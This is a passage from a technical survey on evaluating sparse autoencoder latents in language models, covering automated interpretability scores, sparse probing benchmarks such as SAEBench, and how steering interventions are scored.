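The last step is less trivial than it looks. SAEBench uses the detection test with only 14 passages per latent. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these are the two with the highest activations, two drawn with probability proportional to activation, and ten drawn at random. A sparse latent is silent on nearly all random passages, so a judge that rejected everything would be right about 10 times out of 14, for an accuracy of 0.71. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the two kinds of passage separately:

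$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of controls rejected}\big)$$

The judge that rejects everything now gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Component, description and judge

A low score can have three causes. The component may be incoherent, so that no short description fits it, like the neuron that fires on both academic citations and Korean text. It may be coherent but badly described. Or the description may be fine and the judge too weak to apply it.

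Scores also depend on which model acts as the judge. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had several models rate whether a described concept was absent, partly present or clearly present in a passage, and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave a usable answer only 9% of the time. GPT-4o mini, which is also SAEBench's judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages where the concept was absent and 79% of those where it was clearly present, but on only 45% of those where it was partly present. Even with a capable judge, scores are least trustworthy for these borderline passages.

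The choice of explainer seems to matter less once the model is good enough. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both scored about as well as a human's. They had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's scores. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) changed the form of the description instead, replacing free text with a small structured language. The resulting descriptions were about as accurate as free text, but shorter and more consistent.

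One way to find the cause of a low score is to check the component before its description. *DECODE* (2026) presents an interactive tool in which users first compare pairs of latents to see whether each is coherent and distinct from the other. For latents that pass, users then look for the pattern in the activating passages before reading the generated descriptions. A description passes if it fits all the activating passages and separates them from the rest. This process is slow, but it avoids rejecting a latent because its description is poor.

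An ordinary score mixes the effects of all three causes with those of the choice of text and sampling. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) finds that such pipeline choices together affect scores more than the SAE's architecture does.

### Tests that need no description

Testing only whether a component is coherent doesn't require a description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts a test from research on topic models. A judge sees five passages, four that activate the latent and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating passages all come from the same decile of activation strength, so the test can also show whether a latent makes sense when it is only weakly active.

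Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. But Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders, so using it as the judge would have made a mostly interpretable dictionary look uninterpretable. Leaving out the description therefore removes one of the three causes of a low score, but a weak judge can still cause one.

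The human intruder scores correlate fairly well with fuzzing scores (0.69) and less well with detection scores (0.50). Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that needs much less compute, in which an embedding model with 22 million parameters checks whether activating passages resemble each other more than they resemble other text. Its scores were often close to chance and had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, probably because such a model represents the whole passage and not the highlighted token.

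The sort evaluation instead tests whether a judge can tell two components apart. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly describe it in the August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The judge sees the strongest activating passages of two latents and one further passage, and decides which latent that passage is more likely to activate. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The evaluation tests coherence, since a latent's strongest examples only help the judge if its other examples resemble them. When the two latents are closely related, it can also test whether their meanings are distinguishable.

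A companion test, the contrastive evaluation, came about because the same researchers kept finding that a "flower" latent, for example, might fire on one kind of flower but not another. A language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one contains a given concept. For each latent that fires on only one of the two, the judge sees examples of the latent's activations and has to say which sentence activated it.

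Anthropic used both tests to compare several SAE designs. It found that the newer designs beat the basic one, but the tests were probably too coarse to rank the newer designs against each other. The comparison is also partly circular, because the team had chosen these metrics from a larger set for improving along with the SAE's training loss, and that loss can favor wrong dictionaries. The sort evaluation here also used random pairs of latents, which are usually easy to tell apart.

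### Near misses

The same weakness affects the main pipeline. Suppose a latent fires only on French legal text, and its description is "French text". The test set has 50 activating passages and 50 random controls from a mostly English corpus, and one of the controls is in French. The judge accepts all 50 activating passages and rejects 49 of the controls, so the balanced accuracy is 0.99. If the controls were all French recipes and news reports, the judge would accept them too, and the score would drop to 0.5 even though the latent and its description had not changed.

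A description's precision is the share of passages matching it that activate the component, and its recall is the share of activating passages that it covers. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". Random control passages barely test precision, because few of them contain "stop". This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific, because random text then contains even fewer near misses.

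Puri and colleagues show that this happens with real descriptions. They took published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by an explainer that its developers had tuned on the simulation score. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low "purity" (average precision), which is high only if the strongest activations fall on passages that contain the described concept. Keeping only the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores lowered purity.

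The dictionary itself is a good source of near misses. Latents with similar decoder directions often have related meanings, so text that activates a neighboring latent makes a harder control. EleutherAI tried this early on but did not fully account for similar latents that fire together. Delisle and Tan use only passages on which the neighbor fires and the tested latent does not. For each latent, they use up to 50 of these passages and up to 50 random controls, and report the two results separately. They also have two language models write descriptions, and each model tests only the other's.

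Harder controls introduce a new ambiguity. With feature absorption, for example, the "starts with S" latent stays off on some S-words, and one of these could well end up among the near misses. The judge would correctly say that the word fits the description, and the score would fall because of a flaw in the latent rather than in the description.

Another approach is to search for counterexamples. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent that proposes several competing descriptions and writes prompts designed to tell them apart. For the latent above, it could test whether a French recipe makes the latent fire. On SAE latents in Gemma-2 models and neurons in another type of model, the agent's descriptions were better than those written in a single pass.

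### Controls that give away the answer

Controls can also be too easy for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how well one can do at fuzzing without looking at the description. It used 1,001 stored runs on 500 latents of a GPT-2 small dictionary, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions.

The leak comes from how the software marks tokens. In an activating passage, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum. In a control, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, including weakly active ones. Controls therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number of marks in the controls, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language-model judges, which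 read the descriptions, reached 0.838. A second rule that was not given this number in advance reached 0.902 on 500 further latents, against 0.844 for the judges.

The judges may not have been counting marks, however. When Chen gave the controls the same pattern of marks as the activating passages, the counting rule fell to 0.499, while the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. The one published gap between two dictionaries that Chen could rescore also hardly changed. Rankings based on fuzzing may therefore well be right, but a score of 0.84 on such data is by itself weak evidence about the description. SAEBench does not have this leak because its detection test shows passages without marks. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test puts random marks on its intruders, so it would be worth checking in the same way.

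Simulation scores have a related weakness. The usual test data mix the passages that activate a component most strongly with random ones, so a judge can get a good correlation by telling the two kinds apart, without knowing which tokens activate the component. Chen took 400 of the neurons from Bills and colleagues' study and used each passage's true average activation as the prediction for every token in it. This gave a mean correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. No judge could know those averages, but the result shows how much of the score can come from differences between passages alone.

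A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with the descriptions shuffled among the components. Chen did this for 49 GPT-2 latents, using text cut at random positions so that the activating token could be anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, had a mean correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so the score in this test clearly came from the descriptions. Chen recommends that papers also report the best result possible on the same passages without the description.

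### Strong and weak activations

A description written from a latent's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based only on the top passages with descriptions based on the whole range. The top-only descriptions were more specific and better at rejecting controls, but they covered fewer activating passages, and their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. But if passages are sampled evenly from all deciles, the explainer may write a description too broad to be informative.

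When the test set consists of strong activations, the explainer and the judge see the same narrow part of the latent's behavior, so the description passes and the problem is entirely hidden. SAEBench's four activating passages only partly fix this, because two are the strongest and the other two favor strong activations.

For many latents, weak activations are meaningful and need explaining too. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, accuracy in the lowest activation decile was up to 20 percentage points below the highest but still well above chance, and the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% in every decile.

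Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activate the latent and the intruder differs only in its activation decile. If a latent stood for one thing being present or absent, the deciles would look alike and accuracy would be near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With four passages from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it found the intruder only about 13% of the time. This is probably because the weak passages have less in common, so one of them looks more out of place than the strong one.

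The choice of passages can decide which decomposition looks better. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran sort evaluations on neurons and transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B. With passages from the top of each component's activation range, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. With passages from across the range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores. Similarly, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that descriptions of transcoder features stay more accurate at low activations than descriptions of SAE latents.

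A stricter test also requires the description to predict how strongly a latent activates. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by activation strength, with an extra bin for no activation. The judge guesses each document's bin from the description, and the score is the Spearman correlation between guessed and true bins over 50 documents. This recovers some of the detail of simulation without requiring a prediction for every token.

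### Does the component fire on everything that fits?

All of these tests start from passages on which the component is known to fire. A component's sensitivity is how often it fires on text that contains the concept, and the standard pipeline hardly measures this. If a concept is rare, random controls almost never contain it, so a latent that misses half of the relevant text can still get a near-perfect score.

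Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested this in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), on latents that Anthropic had used as showcase examples for its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 short texts to each latent's concept on a scale from 0 to 10. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to test. The latents for the other three (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions) did not fire on most of the texts that contained their concept, including texts rated highly relevant. For example, the tourist attraction latent did not fire on a passage about flying over Angkor Wat.

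The latent may fail to activate on some texts of the kind it usually responds to, or the label "tourist attractions" may be broader than what the latent responds to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, distinguish between these explanations by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating passages for each latent, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured what share of them activated the latent.

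They applied this to a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the generated texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. To check whether poor generated texts explained the failures, they had human raters compare texts that had failed to activate a latent with its real activating passages, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages.

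So real holes exist, but they are much less common in this study than the Anthropic result suggests. Overly broad labels probably explain much of the difference. The samples also differ. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired rarely or that stopped firing when they shortened the passage, which removed nearly four-fifths of their original 10,000. Their figures therefore describe common latents with fairly simple triggers.

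Average sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92–0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Smaller dictionaries of seven designs showed the same trend, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested training is meant to prevent such problems. In contrast, Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents get higher description scores. A narrow latent is easier to describe, but it is more likely to miss text that its description covers.

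### What activates a component and what it does

A description can be right about which inputs activate a component and still predict its effects poorly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a component that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the component promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", so neither "business competition" nor "war" would be an adequate description.

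They compare three sources of evidence for an explainer:

- **Activating passages**, as in the standard pipeline.
- **Vocabulary projection.** Multiply the component's output vector by the model's final matrix, and list the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers most. This takes a single matrix multiplication.
- **Token change.** Amplify the component while the model runs on random prompts, and list the tokens whose scores change most.

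They then test each description in two ways. For inputs, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five activate the component more on average. For outputs, they generate text while amplifying the component, and again while amplifying each of two random ones. A judge has to pick the set of texts that matches the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

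Descriptions based on a component's inputs do best on the input test, and those based on its outputs do best on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from activating passages passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for vocabulary projection and 74% for token change. For SAE latents in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from activating passages passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for vocabulary projection. Combining all three kinds of evidence beat any single kind on both tests, except that descriptions chosen for their simulation score did slightly better on the input test for the Llama neurons. The input test is lenient because it only requires the activating sentences to score higher on average, so its pass rates are not comparable with detection accuracy.

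*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the GPT-4 descriptions of neurons from Bills and colleagues' study. It found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little causal effect on the concepts in their descriptions.

A low detection or fuzzing score can therefore belong to a component with a clear function. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the contexts in which such words are likely to come next have no simple description. To score latents like this one, they amplify the latent and measure how much more likely a judge finds the description z after reading the steered text than after reading ordinary output:

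$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A strong enough intervention can make any latent look easy to describe by forcing the model to repeat a few words, so comparisons need to hold the intervention's strength fixed. Paulo and colleagues fix the KL divergence between the model's steered and ordinary predictions. At a fixed strength, the latents of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a randomly initialized one. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so discarding latents that are hard to describe by their inputs would remove some latents whose effects are easiest to describe.

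## Sparse probing: does a known concept sit in a few components?

Sparse probing starts from a concept that people have already labeled, such as "this text is in French", and looks for the few components that represent it. An automated interpretability score instead starts from a component and measures how well a concept fits it. Because the labels supply the right answers, sparse probing needs neither a description nor a language model as judge.

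### Probes and k-sparse probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a labeled property of the input from a model's activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. An ordinary (dense) probe can use every entry of the activation vector, so it can't show whether any one component carries the concept. A k-sparse probe can use only k components, and fitting one takes four steps:

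1. **Record activations.** Run the model on a set P of texts with the concept and a set N of texts without it, and record the activation z of every component. A text has many tokens, so use either the last token's activations or an average over all tokens.
2. **Rank the components** by how much their mean activation differs between the two sets.
3. **Keep the top k** and fit a logistic regression on them.
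4. **Measure accuracy** on texts that played no part in the ranking or the fitting.

The ranking score of component i, and the probability that the finished probe gives to the concept, are

$$d_i = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} z_i(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} z_i(x)\right|, \qquad p(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i(x)\Big)$$

where S is the set of k components kept, the weights w and the constant b come from the fit, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

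Ranking is a shortcut that avoids trying every possible set of k components, which would take far too long. Karvonen and colleagues chose it for SAEBench because earlier work had found it about as good as more complex methods. It can pick the wrong component, since it compares raw activations. For example, if two latents never fire on negatives, one that fires at strength 50 on a fifth of the positives has a mean difference of 10, and one that fires at strength 5 on all of them has a mean difference of 5. A probe with k = 1 would use the first, even though the second is a perfect detector.

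With k = 1, logistic regression amounts to choosing a threshold on one activation. If a latent fires on 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, a probe that predicts positive whenever the latent fires classifies 80% of the positives and 95% of the negatives correctly. Its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so this latent could still be a poor detector of a rare concept. If 100 texts in 10,000 contain the concept, the latent fires on 80 of them and on 495 of the other 9,900, so about six out of seven detections are false positives.

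### One latent or sixteen

Suppose a dictionary has no general latent for French, but has sixteen narrower ones. Each fires on a different 5% of the French texts and never on non-French texts. A probe with k = 1 can use only one of them and has a balanced accuracy of 0.525, hardly better than guessing. A probe with k = 16 can combine them to cover 80% of the French texts, which raises balanced accuracy to 0.90.

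The second score is higher than the single latent's score above, but there is no single "French latent" to read or switch off. A larger k also lets the probe subtract one latent from another, so latents that each mix several concepts can still combine into a good classifier. A high score at k = 1 therefore shows that one component tracks the label closely, while a high score at k = 16 shows only that a small group contains the information.

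Karvonen and colleagues report k = 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on k = 1, because a single latent per concept is easiest for people to use. They acknowledge that models may spread some concepts over several latents. SAEBench's feature absorption test uses the gain from each additional latent, counting the latent as a split-off part of the concept if it raises the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by more than 0.03.

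### From neurons to SAEBench

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used k-sparse probes to look for over 100 properties in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to broad properties of the context, such as the text being Python code. In the early layers, many properties, such as the compound "social security", were readable only from combinations of polysemantic neurons. Because each probe used only a few neurons, it also had less capacity to memorize accidental patterns in its training data.

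Gao and colleagues applied sparse probing to SAEs, using 61 yes-or-no datasets and k fixed at 1. They fitted a separate probe to every latent instead of ranking the latents first, then recorded the lowest cross-entropy loss among the probes. The latents of their GPT-4 SAEs improved on this measure throughout training, even though SAE training uses no labels.

SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. They cover people's professions, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of a file, and the topic of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The software averages each latent's activation over up to 128 tokens.

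On Gemma-2-2B, every SAE clearly beat the baseline accuracy of 0.65, which the same kind of probe reached on single residual-stream channels (entries of the activation vector). But different designs scored similarly. Basic ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best at k = 1, although ReLU SAEs were the worst on loss recovered.

Beating 0.65 is a low bar. Gurnee and colleagues explain that there is no reason to expect features to line up with residual-stream channels, whereas each neuron has its own nonlinearity, which makes it more likely to be meaningful on its own. Beating the residual-stream baseline therefore doesn't show that SAE latents are better than neurons.

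Large dictionaries also have more chances to match a concept by luck. The activation vector of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 channels, and an SAE with 65,000 latents has 28 times as many candidates. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on this model with either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed at random values, or with decoder directions that had to stay close to random ones. These SAEs scored about 0.69 on SAEBench's sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Training could still adjust their other parts, so they were not entirely random, but a score of 0.70 is still weak evidence that a dictionary has learned a concept.

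### Isolating a concept and classifying well

Sparse probing scores are easy to misread because they could measure either whether the dictionary isolates the concept, meaning that one or a few latents track it, or whether the dictionary helps to build a better classifier than a probe on the raw activation vector. A dictionary could isolate a concept very well and still be useless for building a better classifier, if dense probes already classify almost perfectly.

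The best single latent's score is hard to interpret without a dense probe's score for comparison. If the dense probe scores 0.95 and the latent scores 0.72, the model represents the concept but the dictionary has not isolated it. If both score 0.72, the limit probably lies in the model or the labels.

A dictionary's latents are computed from the activation vector, so they cannot contain more information than it does, but they could make that information easier to use. With only ten labeled examples, a dense probe has to fit thousands of weights and can easily overfit, whereas a probe on a dictionary with a latent for the concept would only need to pick the right latent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

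### The 113-dataset study

The study used 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page, or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B and the public Gemma Scope SAEs, with the activation vector taken at the last token of each text.

For the SAE probes, they ranked latents by mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They used five baselines on the raw vector: logistic regression, regression on its principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

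The score was AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a latent that is either on or off, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so the latent in the first example would again score 0.875.

If researchers try many probes and report the best test score, that score may be high just by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score from a "quiver" of methods, then uses it on the test data. They compared the test scores when the quiver held only the five baselines and when it also included SAE probes. This doesn't work when the validation data are misleading, so for label noise and distribution shift they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

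| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Picked on 14 of 113 datasets; average test AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
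| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with test texts translated or otherwise altered | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes won on some datasets, but a practitioner could not reliably tell in advance which ones. The main results, except those for distribution shift, also held on Llama-3.1-8B, where SAEs did well on a few more datasets.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's maximum activation over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes used the maximum over all tokens but the baselines still used only the last one. When the baselines also included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent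 wins had come from giving the SAE probes more text.

This is strong evidence against using these SAEs as general-purpose classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether they found the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might offer only a small advantage over ordinary probing.

Their datasets have since become part of the test for the first question. SAEBench's newer version of sparse probing, called sae-probes, uses them and chooses the strength of the regression's penalty by cross-validation. Chanin ran both versions on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents:

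| Version | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| sae-probes, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 |

The same dictionary scores better on the newer version at k = 1 and worse at k = 5, so results from the two versions are not interchangeable. In that audit, Chanin judges sae-probes to be the most reliable of the SAEBench metrics.

### Why dense probes win

The simplest explanation is that SAEs lose information. An SAE reconstructs the activation vector imperfectly, and a probe on its latents can't use whatever they leave out. The results on the 113 datasets fit this explanation, since probes did better on SAEs with a higher L0, and on almost every dataset the score rose as the probe used more latents.

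Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, suspect that having too few latents is another cause. If a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, some features get no latent of their own. The SAE can then lower its squared error by mixing a missing feature into the latent of a correlated one, as it can when L0 is too low. In a toy model with one latent and two features, where the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent pointed mostly along the first but also contained about a quarter as much of the second. Such mixing makes a latent a noisier detector.

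They measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 new latents, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents moved along the new directions. Hedging was much worse in narrow dictionaries, but some remained even at 65,536 latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE width had almost no effect on probe performance. If hedging were the main reason for the poor results, wider SAEs should make clearly better probes, so lost information is the better-supported explanation. This doesn't rule hedging out, because feature absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and could cancel the benefit of greater width.

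### Concepts that nobody has listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Probing starts with a known concept and labeled examples, and there are already many good ways to build a detector from those. SAEs should be more useful when the goal is to discover the concepts, as in "what makes people click on a headline?" A dense probe can predict clicks, but it doesn't return a list of readable reasons.

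Their main example, from a study that Movva led, is a method for generating hypotheses from text. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the latents that predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than skipping the SAE, prompting a language model directly, or using topic models or word counts, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study led by Movva used SAEs to identify which qualities of a response predict human preferences, and found that people's choices often favored toxic responses. Other researchers have used SAEs to find differences between two versions of a model. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applies the approach to economics research, generating many hypotheses and testing them statistically.

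Faulty latents also do less harm in discovery than in detection. A researcher who uses a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks can then label which headlines are about protests and test the hypothesis without the SAE. It no longer matters if the latent missed half of the protest headlines, but a detector built on that latent would still miss those headlines.

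The evidence that SAEs help with discovery comes from a handful of applications, two of them from Movva's own studies. Baselines can sometimes make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE latent that, in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended in a period. They then found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens and looking at where it responded most. But the probe needed labels for human and AI text, and it gives only one direction to investigate, while a dictionary gives many. The case for using SAEs in discovery therefore seems reasonable, but sparse probing supports it only indirectly, on the assumption that a dictionary that isolates known concepts will also isolate unknown ones.

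### What the labels take for granted

Every sparse probing score depends on a list of concepts that someone chose. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their version makes strong assumptions about which features are natural. The list can also be short. SAEBench has 35 tasks, so at k = 1 they can involve at most 35 of 65,000 latents. How general the concepts are also matters. Chanin and colleagues added a test on parts of speech because these are very general and so should appear in the earliest levels of a Matryoshka SAE.

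The model must also represent the concept. Karvonen and colleagues found that results on labeled concepts followed substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M than in Gemma-2-2B, probably because the smaller model represents many of the concepts only weakly. A poor score on Pythia-160M may therefore be only weak evidence about the SAE.

Labels can be wrong. CoLA, one of the 113 datasets, marks sentences as grammatical or not, and it labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE latent agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and far more often than logistic regression did. Over all sentences, the three methods were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse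 where the labels were right. But scoring against the original labels would have counted its correct answers on the disputed sentences as errors.

Even with correct labels, a probe can pick out the wrong latent if the negatives differ from the positives in some other way. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, where a component for anything political will score well if all the negatives are names of other people, and a component for people in general will score well if they are random tokens. In the 113 datasets, one latent described as responding to mathematical and programming notation separated each of three news topics from other text with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by the length of the text.

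A dictionary can also score poorly because its latents are more specific than the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. The latent therefore scores poorly on a label that covers both languages, even though the model may well use a feature specific to the English phrase.

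Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at precision and recall separately to recognize such cases, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. High precision with low recall suggests that the component is more specific than the label, such as a component that responds only to French nouns when the label is French text. Low precision with high recall suggests that the component is more general than the label or responds to several unrelated things.

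Averaging activations over tokens can also hide that a latent covers only part of a concept. Nearly all French passages contain a noun, so a latent for French nouns would have a raised average on them and would look like a latent for French. SAEBench averages in this way, so a dictionary can score well on a general concept when it has only part of one. The 113-dataset study uses last-token activations, which reduces this problem but would miss the same latent whenever a passage ends on a verb.

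## Steering: does changing a component change the right thing?

Probing and automated interpretability mostly observe components while the model runs undisturbed. They can show that a latent is active on French text, but not that it influences what the model writes. Researchers use steering to test this influence directly by changing the component's value during a forward pass and observing how the model's behavior changes.

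### Adding, clamping and swapping

The simplest intervention adds the decoder direction of latent j, written d_j, to the activation vector, scaled by a chosen strength α:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Clamping instead holds the latent at a fixed value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by computing the SAE's reconstruction error first, changing the one latent, and adding the error back after decoding. Everything except latent j then cancels out:

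$$x' = x + \big(c - h_j(x)\big)\, d_j$$

Clamping a latent at c = 100 adds 100 units of its direction where the latent is inactive, but only 70 where its activation is already 30. Steering by addition adds the same amount everywhere. Clamping at c = 0 is zero ablation, the usual way to test the effect of removing a latent.

Swapping takes the values of a set S of latents from a second input, the source:

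$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in S} \big(h_j(x_{\text{source}}) - h_j(x)\big)\, d_j$$

Each latent then has a value that it takes on some text, so the model is less likely to end up in a state it has never been in. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses a version of this on reading-comprehension passages with several questions each. It switches off the latents that most influence the answer to one question and inserts those for another question about the same passage. If the chosen latents carry the relevant information, the model should start to answer the second question.

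All of these interventions need only a direction that the component writes, so they also work for neurons.

### Scoring a steered reply

An evaluation of steering has to check that the intended effect appears, that the model otherwise behaves as before, and that the text stays fluent. Suppose a model is asked to explain how to boil an egg while being steered towards baseball. If it gives a good egg recipe with no baseball in it, the intervention did nothing. If it writes a fluent history of the World Series, it has ignored the instruction. If it replies "baseball baseball baseball", the concept is present but the text is useless.

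*AxBench* has a language model, GPT-4o mini, give each reply 0, 1 or 2 for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F). It combines the three with a harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}, \qquad O = 0 \text{ if any score is } 0$$

A reply that scores 2, 2 and 0 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. The lowest harmonic mean above zero is 1, for a reply that scores 1 on all three counts. So if a method's harmonic means average 0.2 over many replies, at most a fifth of the replies had a harmonic mean above zero, and the rest scored 0 on at least one count.

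The judge's prompt bases the instruction score only on whether the reply is on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of how informative it is. A reply that gives the wrong boiling time for an egg can still get a 2.

### The score depends on the strength

Here is how one latent might do at five strengths. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Combined |
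|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This latent looks useless for steering at strength 10 or 100. Strengths 20 and 40 have the same combined score, although 20 has a faint effect without degrading the reply and 40 has a clear effect but takes the reply off topic.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a latent in Gemma-2 that promotes the word "hair". The model was given the prompt "She saw a" and steered with this latent at different strengths. At a low steering strength, the continuation was about a woman in black clothes, exactly as it was with an unrelated latent at low strength. At the best strength, it was about a girl in the crowd with messy hair. At a high strength, the model repeated "hair" over and over.

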